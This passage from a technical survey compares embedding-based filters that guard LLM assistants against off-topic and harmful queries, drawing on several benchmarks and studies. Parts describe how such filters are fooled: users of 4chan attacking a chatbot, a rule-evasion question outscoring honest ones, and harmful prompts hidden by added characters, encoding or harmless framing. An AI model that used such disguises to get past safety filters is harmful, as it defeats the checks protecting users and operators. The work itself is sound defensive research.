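The ratio depends on the query only through μ·q, so accepting queries with a high ratio is the same as setting a cosine threshold. No other rule with the same rate of false refusals would have fewer misses. Given a set of on-topic examples, the most likely value of μ is their mean scaled to length 1, which is the centroid filter's direction. The best threshold also depends on how common on-topic queries are, but only slightly if the cluster is tight. With κ = 100, raising the share of on-topic queries from 50% to 98% lowers the threshold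 by about 0.04.

The assumption about all other queries is the weaker part. Real embeddings share a large common component with many encoders, so off-topic queries are not spread uniformly. Suppose instead that they form a cluster of their own, with centre μ₋ and tightness κ₋. Taking the ratio of the two densities gives the weights

$$w = \kappa_+\,\mu_+ - \kappa_-\,\mu_-.$$

If the clusters are equally tight, this is the difference of means. If the off-topic cluster is so loose that κ₋ is 0, the second term vanishes and the rule reduces to the centroid filter. Between these cases, the best rule subtracts only part of the off-topic mean. A centroid filter therefore subtracts too little when off-topic queries resemble each other, and a plain difference of means may subtract too much when they are varied.

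LDA instead assumes that both classes follow normal distributions with the same covariance matrix. This can't hold exactly for points on a sphere, although it may be a reasonable approximation in a small region. Logistic regression assumes only that the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the two class probabilities, are a weighted sum of the embedding's entries. All the cases above satisfy this, so logistic regression works for each of them without our having to specify which one applies. However, it has to learn the weights from examples instead of computing them from two averages. An SVM assumes no distribution, but its boundary depends on the examples nearest to it, so a few mislabelled examples there can make it much less accurate.

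### A subject missing from the training examples

"Could you tell me what ADHD is?" has the embedding (0.8, 0, 0, 0.6) in the toy example. No medical question appears among the four training examples. The centroid gives it a score of 0.566, well below the threshold of 0.778, and refuses it. The trained classifier gives it a score of

$$(0, 1, -1, 0)\cdot(0.8, 0, 0, 0.6) = 0,$$

which is exactly on the boundary. Logistic regression reports a probability of 50%, and whether the query passes depends on how the software treats ties.

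The classifier learned to tell exports from cooking, and the ADHD question is about neither. In practice an embedding would never score exactly 0, so a slight resemblance to either topic would decide whether the classifier accepts the question. For example, the embedding of "Could you tell me whether ADHD medicine is regulated?" might slightly resemble export control, at (0.8, 0.2, 0, 0.57). The classifier would score it 0.2 and accept it, while the centroid filter would score it 0.707 and still refuse it.

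The centroid filter accepts directions up to 39° from the laser questions' mean, a cap that covers about 6% of the sphere in four dimensions. The classifier accepts everything within 90° of its own centre, which is half of the sphere. Real queries aren't spread evenly over the sphere, so these percentages are a poor guide to error rates, but they show how much of the sphere the classifier accepts without any training examples there.

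The centroid's caution also has drawbacks. The next table adds a third rule, which subtracts half of the egg questions' mean from the laser questions' mean, giving the weights (0.35, 0.7, −0.35, 0). This is the best direction if on-topic queries are twice as tightly clustered as off-topic ones. Each rule's cut-off is midway between the closest laser and egg questions.

| Query | Centroid (accepts from 0.778) | Full difference (accepts from 0) | Half difference (accepts from 0.385) |
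|---|---|---|---|
| Could you tell me what ADHD is? | 0.566, refused | 0, on the boundary | 0.28, refused |
| laser oscillator licence | 0.707, refused | 1, accepted | 0.70, accepted |
| And the second one? | 0.707, refused | 0, on the boundary | 0.35, refused |
| Does a pressure cooker need an export licence? | 0.824, accepted | 0, on the boundary | 0.41, accepted |

The search phrase shows the benefit of training, because the classifier doesn't lower its score for not being a question. The pressure cooker, at (0.6, 0.57, 0.57, 0), shows a less obvious drawback. It is a proper question for an export-control helpdesk, but the classifier lowers its score for mentioning cooking, because cooking appeared in the training data only in questions to refuse. Half the difference gets all of these right except the follow-up, which no rule can judge without the rest of the conversation. However, the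 four queries are invented, so this result is not evidence that it would do as well on real traffic.

Adding medical questions to the refused examples also helps the classifier refuse other off-topic subjects. If the operator adds two, at (0.8, 0, 0, 0.6) and (0.6, 0, 0, 0.8), the refused mean becomes (0.7, 0, 0.35, 0.35). The difference of means is then (0, 0.7, −0.35, −0.35), and the cut-off rises from 0 to 0.12. A question about football, which neither class contains, still scores 0, but it is now refused because that is below the cut-off. The SVM's cut-off rises above 0 as well. As the refused examples become more varied, each off-topic subject has less weight, and the classifier depends more on whether a query is about export control. A few questions on each of ten subjects should therefore help it refuse questions about an eleventh more reliably than the same number of questions about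 cooking.

### Boundaries that are not flat

Off-topic queries cover many subjects, so the best possible boundary is probably not flat. If they form separate clusters for cooking, medicine and sport, the log-odds are not a weighted sum of the embedding's entries. *MARVEL* (2026) notes that cosine classifiers in general are limited in the same way, by their flat boundaries and by representing each class with a single centre.

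The k-nearest-neighbours method classifies a question by a vote among the most similar labelled examples. It can accept several separate regions and follow boundaries of any shape, but it does not solve the problem of unseen subjects, because the vote depends only on which class is closer and ignores how close it is. The ADHD question has a similarity of 0.64 to both the closest laser question and the closest egg question, so the vote is tied. An exemplar filter with a threshold would refuse the question, since 0.64 is a weak match.

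An SVM can have a curved boundary if it replaces the dot product with a kernel, another measure of similarity. The radial kernel is

$$K(a,b) = e^{-\lVert a-b\rVert^2/h} = e^{-2(1-\cos(a,b))/h},$$

where the second form holds for vectors of length 1. It is therefore cosine similarity with a steeper curve, and the width h determines how quickly an example's influence fades with distance. A query far from all training examples gets a kernel value of almost 0 from each of them, which leaves only the constant b in its score. The SVM then gives all such queries the same verdict, and nothing guarantees that it is a refusal.

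Boosted trees add up the outputs of many small decision trees, each of which tests whether the values at particular positions in the embedding exceed some threshold. In the toy example, one test is enough. A tree could accept anything with an export-control value above 0.3, or anything with a cooking value below 0.3. Both rules classify the four training examples perfectly, so the training data give no reason to prefer either, but only the second accepts the ADHD question.

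One-class methods use only accepted examples and estimate the region they occupy. *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution* (Schölkopf et al., 2001) adapted the SVM to this task. The method separates the examples from the origin by as wide a margin as possible, and a setting ν between 0 and 1 limits the share of examples that may fall outside the region. *Support Vector Novelty Detection* (Weinstein, 2009) reproduces the derivation, which shows that ν = 1 forces all the examples to have equal weight. With ordinary dot products, the vector that new messages are compared with is then the mean of the examples, so a centroid filter is a one-class SVM with ν = 1 and a separately chosen threshold. Smaller values of ν let the method rely on the examples at the edge of the region, so twenty near-copies of one question no longer shift the centre towards them.

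A one-class SVM with a radial kernel can also cover dissimilar subjects. When the helpdesk also covered the canteen, the single mean ranked the ADHD question above "Laser licences?". Averaging radial kernel values over the same four examples, with h = 0.5, gives the ADHD question 0.18 and the laser question 0.33, which is the right order, and the operator did not have to sort the examples by subject. Queries phrased as questions still score higher, though, because a one-class method has no refused examples to correct this.

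In *Reflex-Guard*, boosted trees, which can learn curved boundaries, did only slightly better than logistic regression, which cannot. Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues (2026) trained seven classifiers to detect harmful prompts from the same embeddings, each with 384 numbers and length 1. Logistic regression had a ROC-AUC of 0.984 and stopped 94.7% of the harmful prompts at the chosen threshold. The best boosted trees had a ROC-AUC of 0.990 and stopped 95.9%, while five nearest neighbours had 0.969 and stopped 86.0%. The task may have been easier than real filtering, because all the harmless prompts came from one collection and the harmful ones from others, so a classifier could have done well partly by recognising each collection's style.

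Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, found an even smaller gain when they used a language model's internal state to predict whether an answer was correct. Nearest neighbours, a kernel SVM and distance to two class means were all within 0.02 ROC-AUC of a linear classifier across nine models. Giving each class two or three centres worsened results by 1.3 to 2.4 percentage points, which suggests that correct and incorrect answers each formed a single cluster. Off-topic queries are unlikely to be as uniform, so curved boundaries may help more in a topic filter. Rzepka and colleagues tested only a linear SVM and list non-linear kernels as future work.

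## Which method is more accurate on ordinary off-topic questions?

Trained classifiers have usually been more accurate than similarity rules, but their lead depends on whether their training included off-topic examples like the queries they later receive. When the off-topic test questions came from the same sources as the training examples, SVMs were right more than 90% of the time. When they came from sources absent from training, one SVM let through 40% of general-knowledge questions, while a similarity rule with the same encoder let through 5%. Unlike the export-control study, the three studies below don't test a plain centroid filter, but they compare classifiers with closely related methods.

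### A benchmark of law, finance and health questions

*Guarded Query Routing for Large Language Models* (Šléher, Brach and colleagues, 2025) introduces GQR-Bench, a public test for filters that stand in front of several specialised assistants. The filter must send each query to the law, finance or health assistant, or refuse it. It can learn from about 9,600 questions per subject but gets no examples of off-topic queries, because nobody can prepare a filter for everything users might ask. The test uses 9,000 new questions on the three subjects and 13,457 off-topic texts from seven other datasets.

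A classifier needs counterexamples, so each subject's classifier was trained against the other two subjects. The law classifier, for example, learned to tell law from finance and health. If none of the three classifiers assigns a query to its subject, the filter refuses it. A question about pop music belongs to none of the subjects these classifiers were trained on, just as the question about ADHD belonged to neither of the toy classifier's subjects, exports and cooking.

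The benchmark's score is the harmonic mean of two percentages,

$$\text{score} = \frac{2ab}{a+b},$$

where a is the share of in-domain questions that the filter sends to the right assistant and b is the refusal rate on outside texts, averaged over the seven datasets with equal weight. A filter that refused nothing would score 0 however well it sorted the rest. These are some of the results, in percent:

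| Filter | In-domain correct | Outside refused | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic Router, BGE-small | 90.70 | 35.39 | 50.91 |
| Semantic Router, MiniLM | 90.00 | 42.45 | 57.69 |
| SVM, BGE-small | 99.42 | 71.15 | 82.94 |
| SVM, MiniLM | 86.06 | 63.14 | 72.84 |
| Boosted trees, MiniLM | 92.93 | 68.73 | 79.02 |
| Fine-tuned multilingual BERT | 99.90 | 19.80 | 33.05 |
| WideMLP, a network that reads word counts | 84.49 | 91.25 | 87.74 |
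| GPT-4o mini as a judge | 95.70 | 87.85 | 91.61 |

This comparison tests an SVM against the similarity rule in the Semantic Router library, using two small encoders, BGE-small and MiniLM. With BGE-small, the SVM classified nearly all the in-domain questions correctly and rejected twice as many out-of-domain texts as the router. With MiniLM, the SVM's advantage was less clear because it classified fewer in-domain questions correctly than the router did.

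### General-knowledge questions and insults

Five of the seven outside datasets consist of toxic or hateful posts, including one set in Danish and one in Slovak, so the average mostly measures how filters respond to insults. Only two datasets contain ordinary off-topic questions. Web Questions has 2,032 general-knowledge questions, and the other has 128 questions about machine learning. The refusal rates, in percent, look quite different once they are separated:

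| Filter | Web Questions | Machine learning | Toxic sets, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic Router, BGE-small | 95.4 | 31.3 | 24.2 |
| SVM, BGE-small | 59.7 | 96.9 | 68.3 |
| Semantic Router, MiniLM | 96.7 | 49.2 | 30.3 |
| SVM, MiniLM | 81.9 | 94.5 | 53.1 |
| Boosted trees, MiniLM | 95.5 | 89.8 | 59.2 |
| Fine-tuned multilingual BERT | 7.3 | 0.0 | 26.3 |
| WideMLP | 99.2 | 93.8 | 89.2 |
| GPT-4o mini as a judge | 90.8 | 45.3 | 95.8 |

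With BGE-small, the router did better on Web Questions, letting through about 93 questions while the SVM let through about 819. The SVM did better on Jigsaw, a collection of toxic comments, where it refused 77.47% and the router refused 15.15%. The router also did badly on machine learning, refusing only 40 of the 128 questions, compared with 124 for the SVM.

Which method correctly refuses more of the harmless off-topic questions depends on how the two datasets are averaged. If the datasets count equally, the SVM refused 78% and the router 63%. If every question counts equally, the router refused 92% and the SVM 62%, because Web Questions is 16 times as large as the other dataset and dominates the average. An operator whose users ask mostly trivia would prefer the router, while one whose users ask technical questions from neighbouring fields would prefer the SVM.

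The router's advantage on trivia does not hold for similarity rules in general. With MiniLM, boosted trees refused almost as many Web Questions as the router (95.5% against 96.7%). They also refused more questions from every other outside dataset and sorted more in-domain questions correctly.

Šléher and colleagues attribute the router's weakness to the lack of outside examples. This can't be the whole explanation, because the SVM had no outside examples either, only the contrast between the three subjects. The form of the texts may have contributed. Many patients' messages to doctors and legal forum posts are long and describe a personal situation, and many toxic comments are also long and personal, whereas a typical Web Question is one short sentence. If the encoder responds to length and personal content, it could place a toxic comment closer to a patient's message than it places a trivia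 question. This would be the same problem that question form caused in the toy example, but nobody has tested for it on this benchmark.

### An uneven contest

The comparison favours the classifiers in several ways. One is that they trained on 28,800 questions in total, while the router may have had only 15 example phrases. The paper gives the router's settings as "s=5, t=0.5" without defining s. It could be the number of example phrases per subject, which would fit the paper's description of the method as needing only a few examples per domain. But s could also be the number of stored phrases the router retrieves for each query, which is five by default according to Aurelio AI. In that case the number of examples is unknown.

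The t is almost certainly the threshold, which was 0.5 for both encoders, although a threshold that suits one encoder may not suit another. A higher threshold on GQR-Bench would have made the router refuse more insults, but also more legitimate questions, and results at a single threshold don't show how many. By contrast, the results include WideMLP at three thresholds, and the paper's abstract reports the best of them.

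The SVM had a radial kernel, so its boundary could curve around each subject. Part of its lead may come from that shape, and a linear SVM could have done worse. The router averages the closest matches instead of comparing the query with the mean of all examples. GQR-Bench therefore shows that a nonlinear classifier with ample training data beat an exemplar filter with an untuned threshold, but it did not test a centroid filter against a linear classifier.

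The in-domain figures are also probably too high, because each subject's training and test questions come from the same dataset. A classifier could score 99% partly by recognising how people write on one particular website. The results in Reflex-Guard have the same problem. GPT-4o mini had no training questions from those websites, so its 95.7% is less likely to be inflated in this way.

### Training can make a filter too confident

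The trained filters that performed worst were more powerful models than the SVM. Šléher and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of BERT, adjusting the encoder itself to the task instead of training a classifier on fixed embeddings. Both versions classified 99.9% of in-domain questions correctly but refused only about 20% of outside texts. Neither refused any of the 128 machine-learning questions.

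This happened with a threshold of 0.99, so every question about machine learning got a probability of at least 99% of belonging to law, finance or health. The logistic function gives a probability of 99% at a score of about 4.6. Training can push scores that high because a higher score on a law question always reduces the law classifier's loss, and no training example penalises a high score on a question from outside the three subjects. Fine-tuning probably makes this worse, because the encoder can discard any information that doesn't help to tell the three subjects apart, including signs that a text is about something else. An SVM on a fixed encoder still receives that information.

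Classifiers with several classes often use a softmax, which forces the probabilities to add up to 1, so a query that belongs to none of the classes still gets a likely one. A common precaution is to give each subject its own independent probability, so that all three can be low. BERT was trained this way, but it still seldom gave off-topic queries a low probability for all three subjects.

WideMLP used the same kind of independent probabilities and did much better. It is a neural network with one hidden layer of 1,024 units, and it needs no sentence embedding because its input is a count of the words in a query, ignoring their order and giving rare words more weight. At a threshold of 0.99, it refused at least 80% of every outside dataset. An SVM on the same kind of input scored only 42.39, so word counts alone don't explain WideMLP's performance. But the result shows that a topic filter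 can work without embeddings, at least when the subjects have vocabularies as distinctive as those of law, finance and health.

WideMLP's high refusal rate came mainly from its strict threshold. At 0.75, it got 93.67% of in-domain questions right and refused 73.33% of outside texts. The SVM with BGE-small refused slightly fewer outside texts, 71.15%, and got 99.42% of in-domain questions right. A stricter threshold might have brought the SVM's results closer to WideMLP's, but the paper does not report one.

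The harmonic mean also doesn't show how differently the two filters would serve real users. Suppose 2% of 10,000 queries are outside the three subjects.

| | In-domain errors | Outside queries let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM, BGE-small | 57 | 58 | 115 |
| WideMLP, threshold 0.99 | 1,520 | 18 | 1,538 |

WideMLP scores higher than the SVM, 87.74 against 82.94, but makes 13 times as many errors. Some of the in-domain errors would be queries sent to the wrong assistant rather than refused, but each still fails a legitimate user. At these rates, WideMLP makes fewer errors overall only if more than about 43% of queries are off-topic. It also took longer per query, 3.6 milliseconds against 1.5 for the SVM and its encoder together, so leaving out the embeddings saved no time.

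### Comparing queries with the assistant's instructions

Chua and colleagues wanted a filter that works before an assistant has users, when the operator has no real queries to learn from. Their filters compare each query with the assistant's system prompt instead of example questions. They had GPT-4o write more than 2 million pairs of system prompts and queries, trained two models on them and held back 17,201 pairs for testing.

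One trained model is a bi-encoder, which processes the system prompt and the query separately, then uses added layers to adjust the representation of each text based on the other before classifying the pair. The other trained model is a cross-encoder, which reads both texts as one sequence. The untrained alternatives included cosine similarity between the two embeddings and a nearest-neighbour classifier with only three on-topic and three off-topic examples.

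The table gives all results in percent except ROC-AUC. The last column, which is not in the paper, is calculated from the two columns before it, assuming the test had equal numbers of on-topic and off-topic queries.

| Method | ROC-AUC | Off-topic refused | Refusals that were correct | On-topic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.89 | 42 | 97 | about 1 |
| Nearest neighbours, six examples | 0.90 | 63 | 94 | about 4 |
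| Cross-encoder before training | 0.73 | 93 | 53 | about 82 |
| Trained bi-encoder | 0.99 | 95 | 99 | about 1 |
| Trained cross-encoder | 0.99 | 99 | 99 | about 1 |
| GPT-4o mini as a judge | 0.99 | 99 | 95 | about 5 |

The paper combines the two middle columns into an F1 score, their harmonic mean. The score was 0.59 for cosine similarity, 0.75 for the six-example classifier and 0.97 for the bi-encoder.

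Cosine similarity could rank the queries well and still miss many of the off-topic ones if the threshold is too low. Suppose that four on-topic queries score 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and four off-topic queries score 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.55. The on-topic query scores higher in 15 of the 16 possible pairs of an on-topic and an off-topic query, so the ROC-AUC is 0.94. But a filter that refuses everything below 0.35 stops only two of the four off-topic queries. Raising the threshold to 0.45 would stop a third without refusing any on-topic query.

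The threshold explains only part of cosine similarity's poor result. Cosine similarity and the bi-encoder both refused about 1% of on-topic queries, but cosine similarity caught 42% of off-topic queries and the bi-encoder caught 95%. A looser threshold would have helped only to a degree. If the scores of both classes followed bell curves of equal width, a ROC-AUC of 0.89 would let cosine similarity catch about 67% of off-topic queries while refusing 10% of on-topic ones. To catch 95%, it would have to refuse about 46% of on-topic queries. The real scores don't follow this model exactly, since it predicts a catch rate of about 30% at the strict threshold rather than the actual 42%, but the gap between the methods is clearly large.

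Still, this is a hard test for cosine similarity. "You are a helpful assistant specialised in providing travel advice" and a question about hotels in Paris are different kinds of text, and their embeddings may differ for that reason alone. A centroid of example questions would compare questions with questions. The six-example classifier did this and caught 50% more off-topic queries than cosine similarity, though it also refused more legitimate ones.

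Some of the trained models' accuracy probably comes from GPT-4o having written both the training and the test pairs. Chua and colleagues checked this with 29,635 pairs written by Llama 3.1 (405B). The cross-encoder's refusal rate fell from 99% to 94% and the bi-encoder's from 95% to 90%. These losses are modest, but an LLM wrote the new pairs too. Real users write shorter and vaguer queries, and Chua and colleagues found that their models were slightly weaker on short prompts.

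### Are harmless prompts on-topic?

Chua and colleagues also tested their models on three collections of harmful prompts, pairing each prompt with a randomly chosen system prompt. The bi-encoder refused 99% of the prompts in HarmBench, 97% of those in TrustLLM and 86% of those in an internal collection about Singapore. The cross-encoder, which had been slightly better on the synthetic pairs, refused only 83%, 78% and 74%. A small lead on synthetic data is therefore weak evidence of better accuracy on other traffic. The collections contain no harmless prompts, so these results don't show how many legitimate queries the models would refuse.

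JailbreakBench, a fourth collection, contains both harmful and harmless prompts. The bi-encoder refused 82% of the harmful ones, and 84% of all its refusals were correct by the study's labels. The 84% is hard to interpret because the study doesn't explain how the harmless prompts were labelled. A harmless request for a recipe, paired at random with a travel assistant's instructions, is off-topic, so a topic filter should refuse it. Counting that refusal as an error would understate the filter's accuracy.

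If harmful and harmless prompts were equally common, the figures imply that the bi-encoder refused only about 16% of the harmless ones. It caught 95% of off-topic queries on the synthetic test, so it should have refused nearly all the harmless prompts if their system prompts were chosen at random. Either the authors paired the harmless prompts with suitable system prompts, or the model partly responds to signs of harm instead of topic. In the second case, its results on harmful prompts would overstate how well it recognises ordinary off-topic requests.

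### Questions that people asked a real chatbot

In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Triantafyllopoulos, Qu and colleagues (2025) used questions from the logs of VIRA, a chatbot that informed the public about COVID-19 vaccines. They studied retrieval-augmented generation, in which an assistant bases its answers on relevant material retrieved from a fixed collection. Their filter is meant to detect whether that collection can support an answer, which is a slightly narrower question than whether the query is on topic.

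The study includes a rule that needs only the on-topic examples. It measures the distance from the query to their mean m with the formula

$$d(q) = \sqrt{(q-m)^{\top} S^{-1} (q-m)},$$

where S is the covariance matrix of the on-topic embeddings. This is called the Mahalanobis distance. It resembles a centroid filter but gives more weight to a deviation in a direction where on-topic questions vary little. Another rule uses the distance to the three nearest on-topic examples, which makes it an exemplar filter. Logistic regression and an SVM trained on both on-topic and off-topic questions, after the authors had reduced the embeddings from 768 numbers to about 140.

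For each of 16 subjects, the off-topic queries were questions from the other subjects, in equal number. The accuracies, in percent, include averages for two public collections that cover several subjects each:

| Rule | COVID-19 | Substance use | StackExchange | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the mean | 99.0 | 80.0 | 94.5 | 92.1 |
| Three nearest examples | 97.6 | 97.6 | 95.8 | 93.5 |
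| Logistic regression | 98.1 | 96.7 | 96.3 | 92.5 |
| SVM | 98.5 | 97.2 | 96.2 | 93.0 |

Apart from one figure, the rules are within two percentage points of each other. The COVID-19 data contains only 515 on-topic questions, and the test used a tenth of the data, so the differences in the COVID-19 column represent only a few queries. Training on refused questions as well as on-topic ones improved accuracy only slightly here.

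The exception is substance use, where the filter based on distance to the mean fell to 80.0%, while the one based on the three nearest examples stayed at 97.6%. That collection covers legal and illegal drugs, mental health, treatment and recovery. A single mean may describe such a mixture poorly, while an exemplar filter needs only a few similar questions, as in the toy helpdesk that also answered questions about the canteen. If so, a varied subject is a reason to use nearest examples instead of the mean, but not yet to train a classifier.

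These classifiers had an easier task than those in GQR-Bench, because the off-topic questions in training and testing came from the same subjects. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues then ran a harder test with messages from a real incident, in which users of the message board 4chan attacked the chatbot. The training examples of messages to refuse were attacks written by GPT-4o. On 201 real messages that they had labelled by hand, logistic regression was right 58% of the time and the SVM 60%. Distance to the mean was right 76% of the time, and the three nearest examples 71%.

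Distance to the mean may not be the clear winner its accuracy suggests. Three other rules in the study scored exactly 76.6%, as they would if about 77% of the messages were off-topic and each rule refused every message. Under attack, most queries in the study did fall outside the boundaries of the geometric rules. If that explains the matching scores, distance to the mean did no better than a filter that refuses everyone. The classifiers were less accurate but may have let more legitimate questions through. To settle this, we would need separate rates of false refusals and misses.

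Another test, whose counts are reported separately, used 150 reworded COVID-19 questions and 150 messages from 4chan. It compared GPT-4o as a judge with a Gaussian mixture model, a classifier that describes each class as a set of bell-shaped clusters.

| | COVID-19 questions accepted | 4chan messages refused | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixture model | 134 of 150 | 48 of 150 | 61% |
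| GPT-4o as a judge | 126 of 150 | 89 of 150 | 72% |

Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues call the two methods comparable, which is too favourable to a classifier that let through two thirds of the messages it should have refused. They argue that its mistakes were mild. Human raters scored how relevant the assistant's answers were to the questions, on a scale from 1 to 5. Answers to the 4chan messages that the classifier let through averaged 4.54, and answers to those it refused averaged 4.04. The messages it missed may therefore have been closer to what the assistant could answer. But the ratings measured only whether an answer addressed its question, and the researchers had instructed the LLM never to evade a question. A fluent reply to a message that the chatbot should have refused would also have earned a high rating.

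## Can similarity to allowed examples reveal a harmful request?

Similarity to allowed examples indicates whether a request is on topic, but it indicates little about whether the request is harmful. Kadadekar ranked answers by their similarity to the average safe answer, which separated safe answers from unsafe ones about as well as chance on two datasets and worse than chance on a third. Classifiers trained on both harmful and harmless examples do better, but their best scores come from tests in which a classifier could succeed by recognising which dataset a prompt came from.

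### Two questions about stealing a car

"What's the best way of stealing a car?" asks for help with a crime. With "in GTA 4" added at the end, it asks for help with a video game. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Safe-Embed*, measured how close together 11 sentence encoders place 250 such pairs of a harmful and a harmless question. They corrected each similarity for the encoder's common component:

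$$s = \frac{\cos(a,b) - \bar c}{1 - \bar c},$$

where c̄ is the average cosine similarity between random prompts. This is the earlier formula for encoders with a common component, solved for s, so a value of 0 means that two questions are no more alike than a random pair. The correction can be large, because c̄ was 0.09 for one encoder and 0.72 for another.

Pairs that differ only in context, like the two car questions, had an average corrected similarity of 0.59. Pairs in which the harmless question uses the dangerous word as a figure of speech averaged 0.36. The embeddings of two questions therefore differ more when a word changes meaning than when the same act takes place in a game.

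The two embeddings still differ at a similarity of 0.59. If that difference points in roughly the same direction across pairs, a classifier trained on both harmful and harmless questions can use it, but a centroid filter can't because it is built only from harmless questions.

### Why a harmful question can score higher than an honest one

A harmful question can be closer to the centroid than the allowed examples are. Suppose an embedding has three dimensions, which measure how much a text concerns export control, whether it is about lasers (positive) or satellites (negative), and how much it concerns getting around the rules.

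| Question | Embedding | Similarity to the centroid |
|---|---|---|
| Where are laser oscillators regulated? | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 0.80 |
| What kinds of satellites do the rules cover? | (0.8, −0.6, 0) | 0.80 |
| How do I get round the export rules? | (0.96, 0, 0.28) | 0.96 |

The centroid of the two honest questions is (0.8, 0, 0), because lasers and satellites cancel out, leaving only export control. The third question mentions no particular product, so it is more similar to the centroid than either honest question is. Any threshold that accepts the honest questions therefore also accepts the third.

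Kadadekar gives the general condition. Let m₊ be the mean of the safe embeddings and m₋ the mean of the unsafe ones, with every embedding scaled to length 1. Safe texts have an average similarity of ‖m₊‖ to the safe centroid, and unsafe texts have an average of m₋·m₊/‖m₊‖. The expected gap between the two is

$$\Delta = \frac{\lVert m_+\rVert^2 - m_-\cdot m_+}{\lVert m_+\rVert}.$$

In the example, this is 0.80 − 0.96 = −0.16. A negative gap means that unsafe texts look safer on average than safe ones.

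We cannot determine whether the gap is positive or negative by collecting more safe examples. To prove this, let a be the length of the safe mean and e its direction.

1. Suppose that every unsafe text points either exactly along e, with probability (1 + b)/2, or exactly the opposite way, with probability (1 − b)/2.
2. The mean of the unsafe texts is then b times e, so their average score is b and the gap is a − b.
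3. If a is 0.8, choosing b = 0.6 gives a gap of +0.2, and choosing b = 1 gives a gap of −0.2.
4. The safe texts are identical in both cases, so no amount of safe data can reveal which case holds.

Real unsafe texts are never arranged this neatly, but the proof only has to show that the expected gap can be positive or negative. Using the difference of means, m₊ − m₋, makes the expected gap ‖m₊ − m₋‖², which can't be negative. This guarantees only that the averages are in the right order, so many individual texts may still be ranked wrongly.

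The proof also applies to topic filters. A single centroid is usually enough for them because off-topic texts tend to have little in common with the on-topic mean, which keeps m₋·m₊ small. The published detector that Kadadekar uses as an example, which scores answers by their similarity to a safe centroid, had a similarly easy task because the bad answers were on different topics from the safe ones.

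### Safe and unsafe answers to the same prompts

To see what happens when the topic stays the same, Kadadekar used three public collections of language models' answers to users' prompts. From BeaverTails, Kadadekar kept only prompts with both safe and unsafe answers, and from PKU-SafeRLHF, pairs of one safe and one unsafe answer to the same prompt. People had labelled the answers in both collections. Kadadekar treats the third, Aegis 2.0, as secondary evidence because a panel of LLMs supplied its labels and its prompts were not matched.

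Four encoders turned the answers into embeddings. Two were ordinary sentence encoders, including all-MiniLM-L6-v2, and two averaged the internal states of Qwen language models. No prompt had answers in both the training data and the test data. The table gives the ROC-AUC on the test answers, from the worst encoder to the best.

| Rule | BeaverTails | PKU-SafeRLHF | Aegis 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the safe centroid | 0.509–0.545 | 0.457–0.501 | 0.358–0.405 |
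| Length of the answer | 0.529 | 0.595 | 0.554 |
| Twelve features of style | 0.561 | 0.640 | 0.615 |
| Difference of means | 0.588–0.622 | 0.668–0.738 | 0.754–0.793 |
| Logistic regression | 0.632–0.695 | 0.733–0.843 | 0.818–0.857 |

The embeddings do contain information about safety, since logistic regression could extract it in all three collections, but the safe centroid captured almost none of it. On PKU-SafeRLHF and Aegis, counting characters ranked the answers better than the safe centroid did with any encoder. A classifier using only twelve surface features, such as punctuation and average word length, beat the centroid in all 12 combinations of collection and encoder.

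Reversing the centroid's scores would change the result on Aegis from 0.36 to 0.64 but worsen the result on BeaverTails. An operator would need labelled unsafe answers to know whether to reverse the scores, and anyone with enough of those answers to decide may as well use them to compute the difference of means.

The results look worse still at a fixed threshold. Kadadekar set each threshold so that at most 5% of the unsafe answers in a separate validation set would pass, then counted how many safe answers passed in the test set:

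| Collection | Safe centroid | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 3.7–8.2% | 6.7–9.5% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 3.9–6.1% | 15.3–26.3% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 0.4–4.5% | 18.9–29.1% |

The centroid did about as well as a filter that accepts one answer in twenty at random, which would also pass 5% of the safe ones. The difference of means was clearly better on two of the collections but still refused at least 70% of safe answers. Kadadekar concludes that these scores are suitable for diagnosis but not for filtering.

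### Can unlabelled traffic replace harmful examples?

In theory, an operator can avoid collecting harmful examples by subtracting the mean of unlabelled traffic from the safe mean. Kadadekar tested the idea with samples that shared no prompts with the training or test data.

When 29 to 57% of the unlabelled answers were unsafe, the method recovered some to most of the improvement. Its ROC-AUC was 0.58 to 0.61 on BeaverTails, 0.62 to 0.67 on PKU-SafeRLHF and 0.56 to 0.71 on Aegis. When only 5% were unsafe, its ROC-AUC fell to 0.46 to 0.56 across the three collections. Using 80 to 634 labelled unsafe answers from other prompts instead gave 0.57 to 0.79.

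When 5% of the unlabelled answers are unsafe, their mean differs from the safe mean by only a twentieth of the gap between the safe and unsafe means. The safe answers in the two samples also differed, by 0.64 to 1.40 times that gap, so even in the best case this accidental difference was about 13 times as large as the signal. Probably far fewer than 5% of the queries to a public helpdesk are harmful, so its unlabelled traffic would be little use for finding the direction of harm.

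### What the audit leaves open

Kadadekar scored answers, but an input filter scores queries, where harm may be easier to find. A harmful query often states its purpose in one sentence. An answer can be unsafe because of a detail late in a long paragraph, and pooling may dilute that detail. The audit also excludes one-class SVMs and other methods that estimate the region occupied by safe examples, and it covers only English.

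The test holds the topic fixed by design, which makes it harder than screening general traffic. To measure how much harder, Kadadekar used a two-centroid filter to predict from the prompts alone whether the unseen answers were unsafe. Its ROC-AUC was 0.68 to 0.83 on the full collections but 0.50 to 0.55 on the matched ones. Some subjects attract unsafe answers far more than others, so a filter can appear to detect harm when it has only learned which subjects are risky. That may be good enough for a general chatbot, but at an export-control helpdesk, smugglers and honest exporters ask about the same subject, so the filter can't use the subject to tell them apart.

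### Seven classifiers and three disguises

Ahmed and colleagues did score queries, and their results look much better. At a threshold of 0.25, logistic regression had an F1 score of 0.942, the best boosted trees had 0.955 and five nearest neighbours had 0.908. Nearest neighbours refused the fewest harmless prompts, and 96.3% of its refusals were correct, but it caught the fewest harmful prompts.

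They then tested the boosted trees on harmful prompts in three kinds of disguise:

| Disguise | Prompts | Caught at 0.25 | Caught at 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningless characters added to the request | 60 | 100% | 100% |
| Request written in an encoded form, then decoded by the filter | 100 | 100% | 100% |
| Request placed inside a harmless-looking framing | 60 | 0% | 100% |

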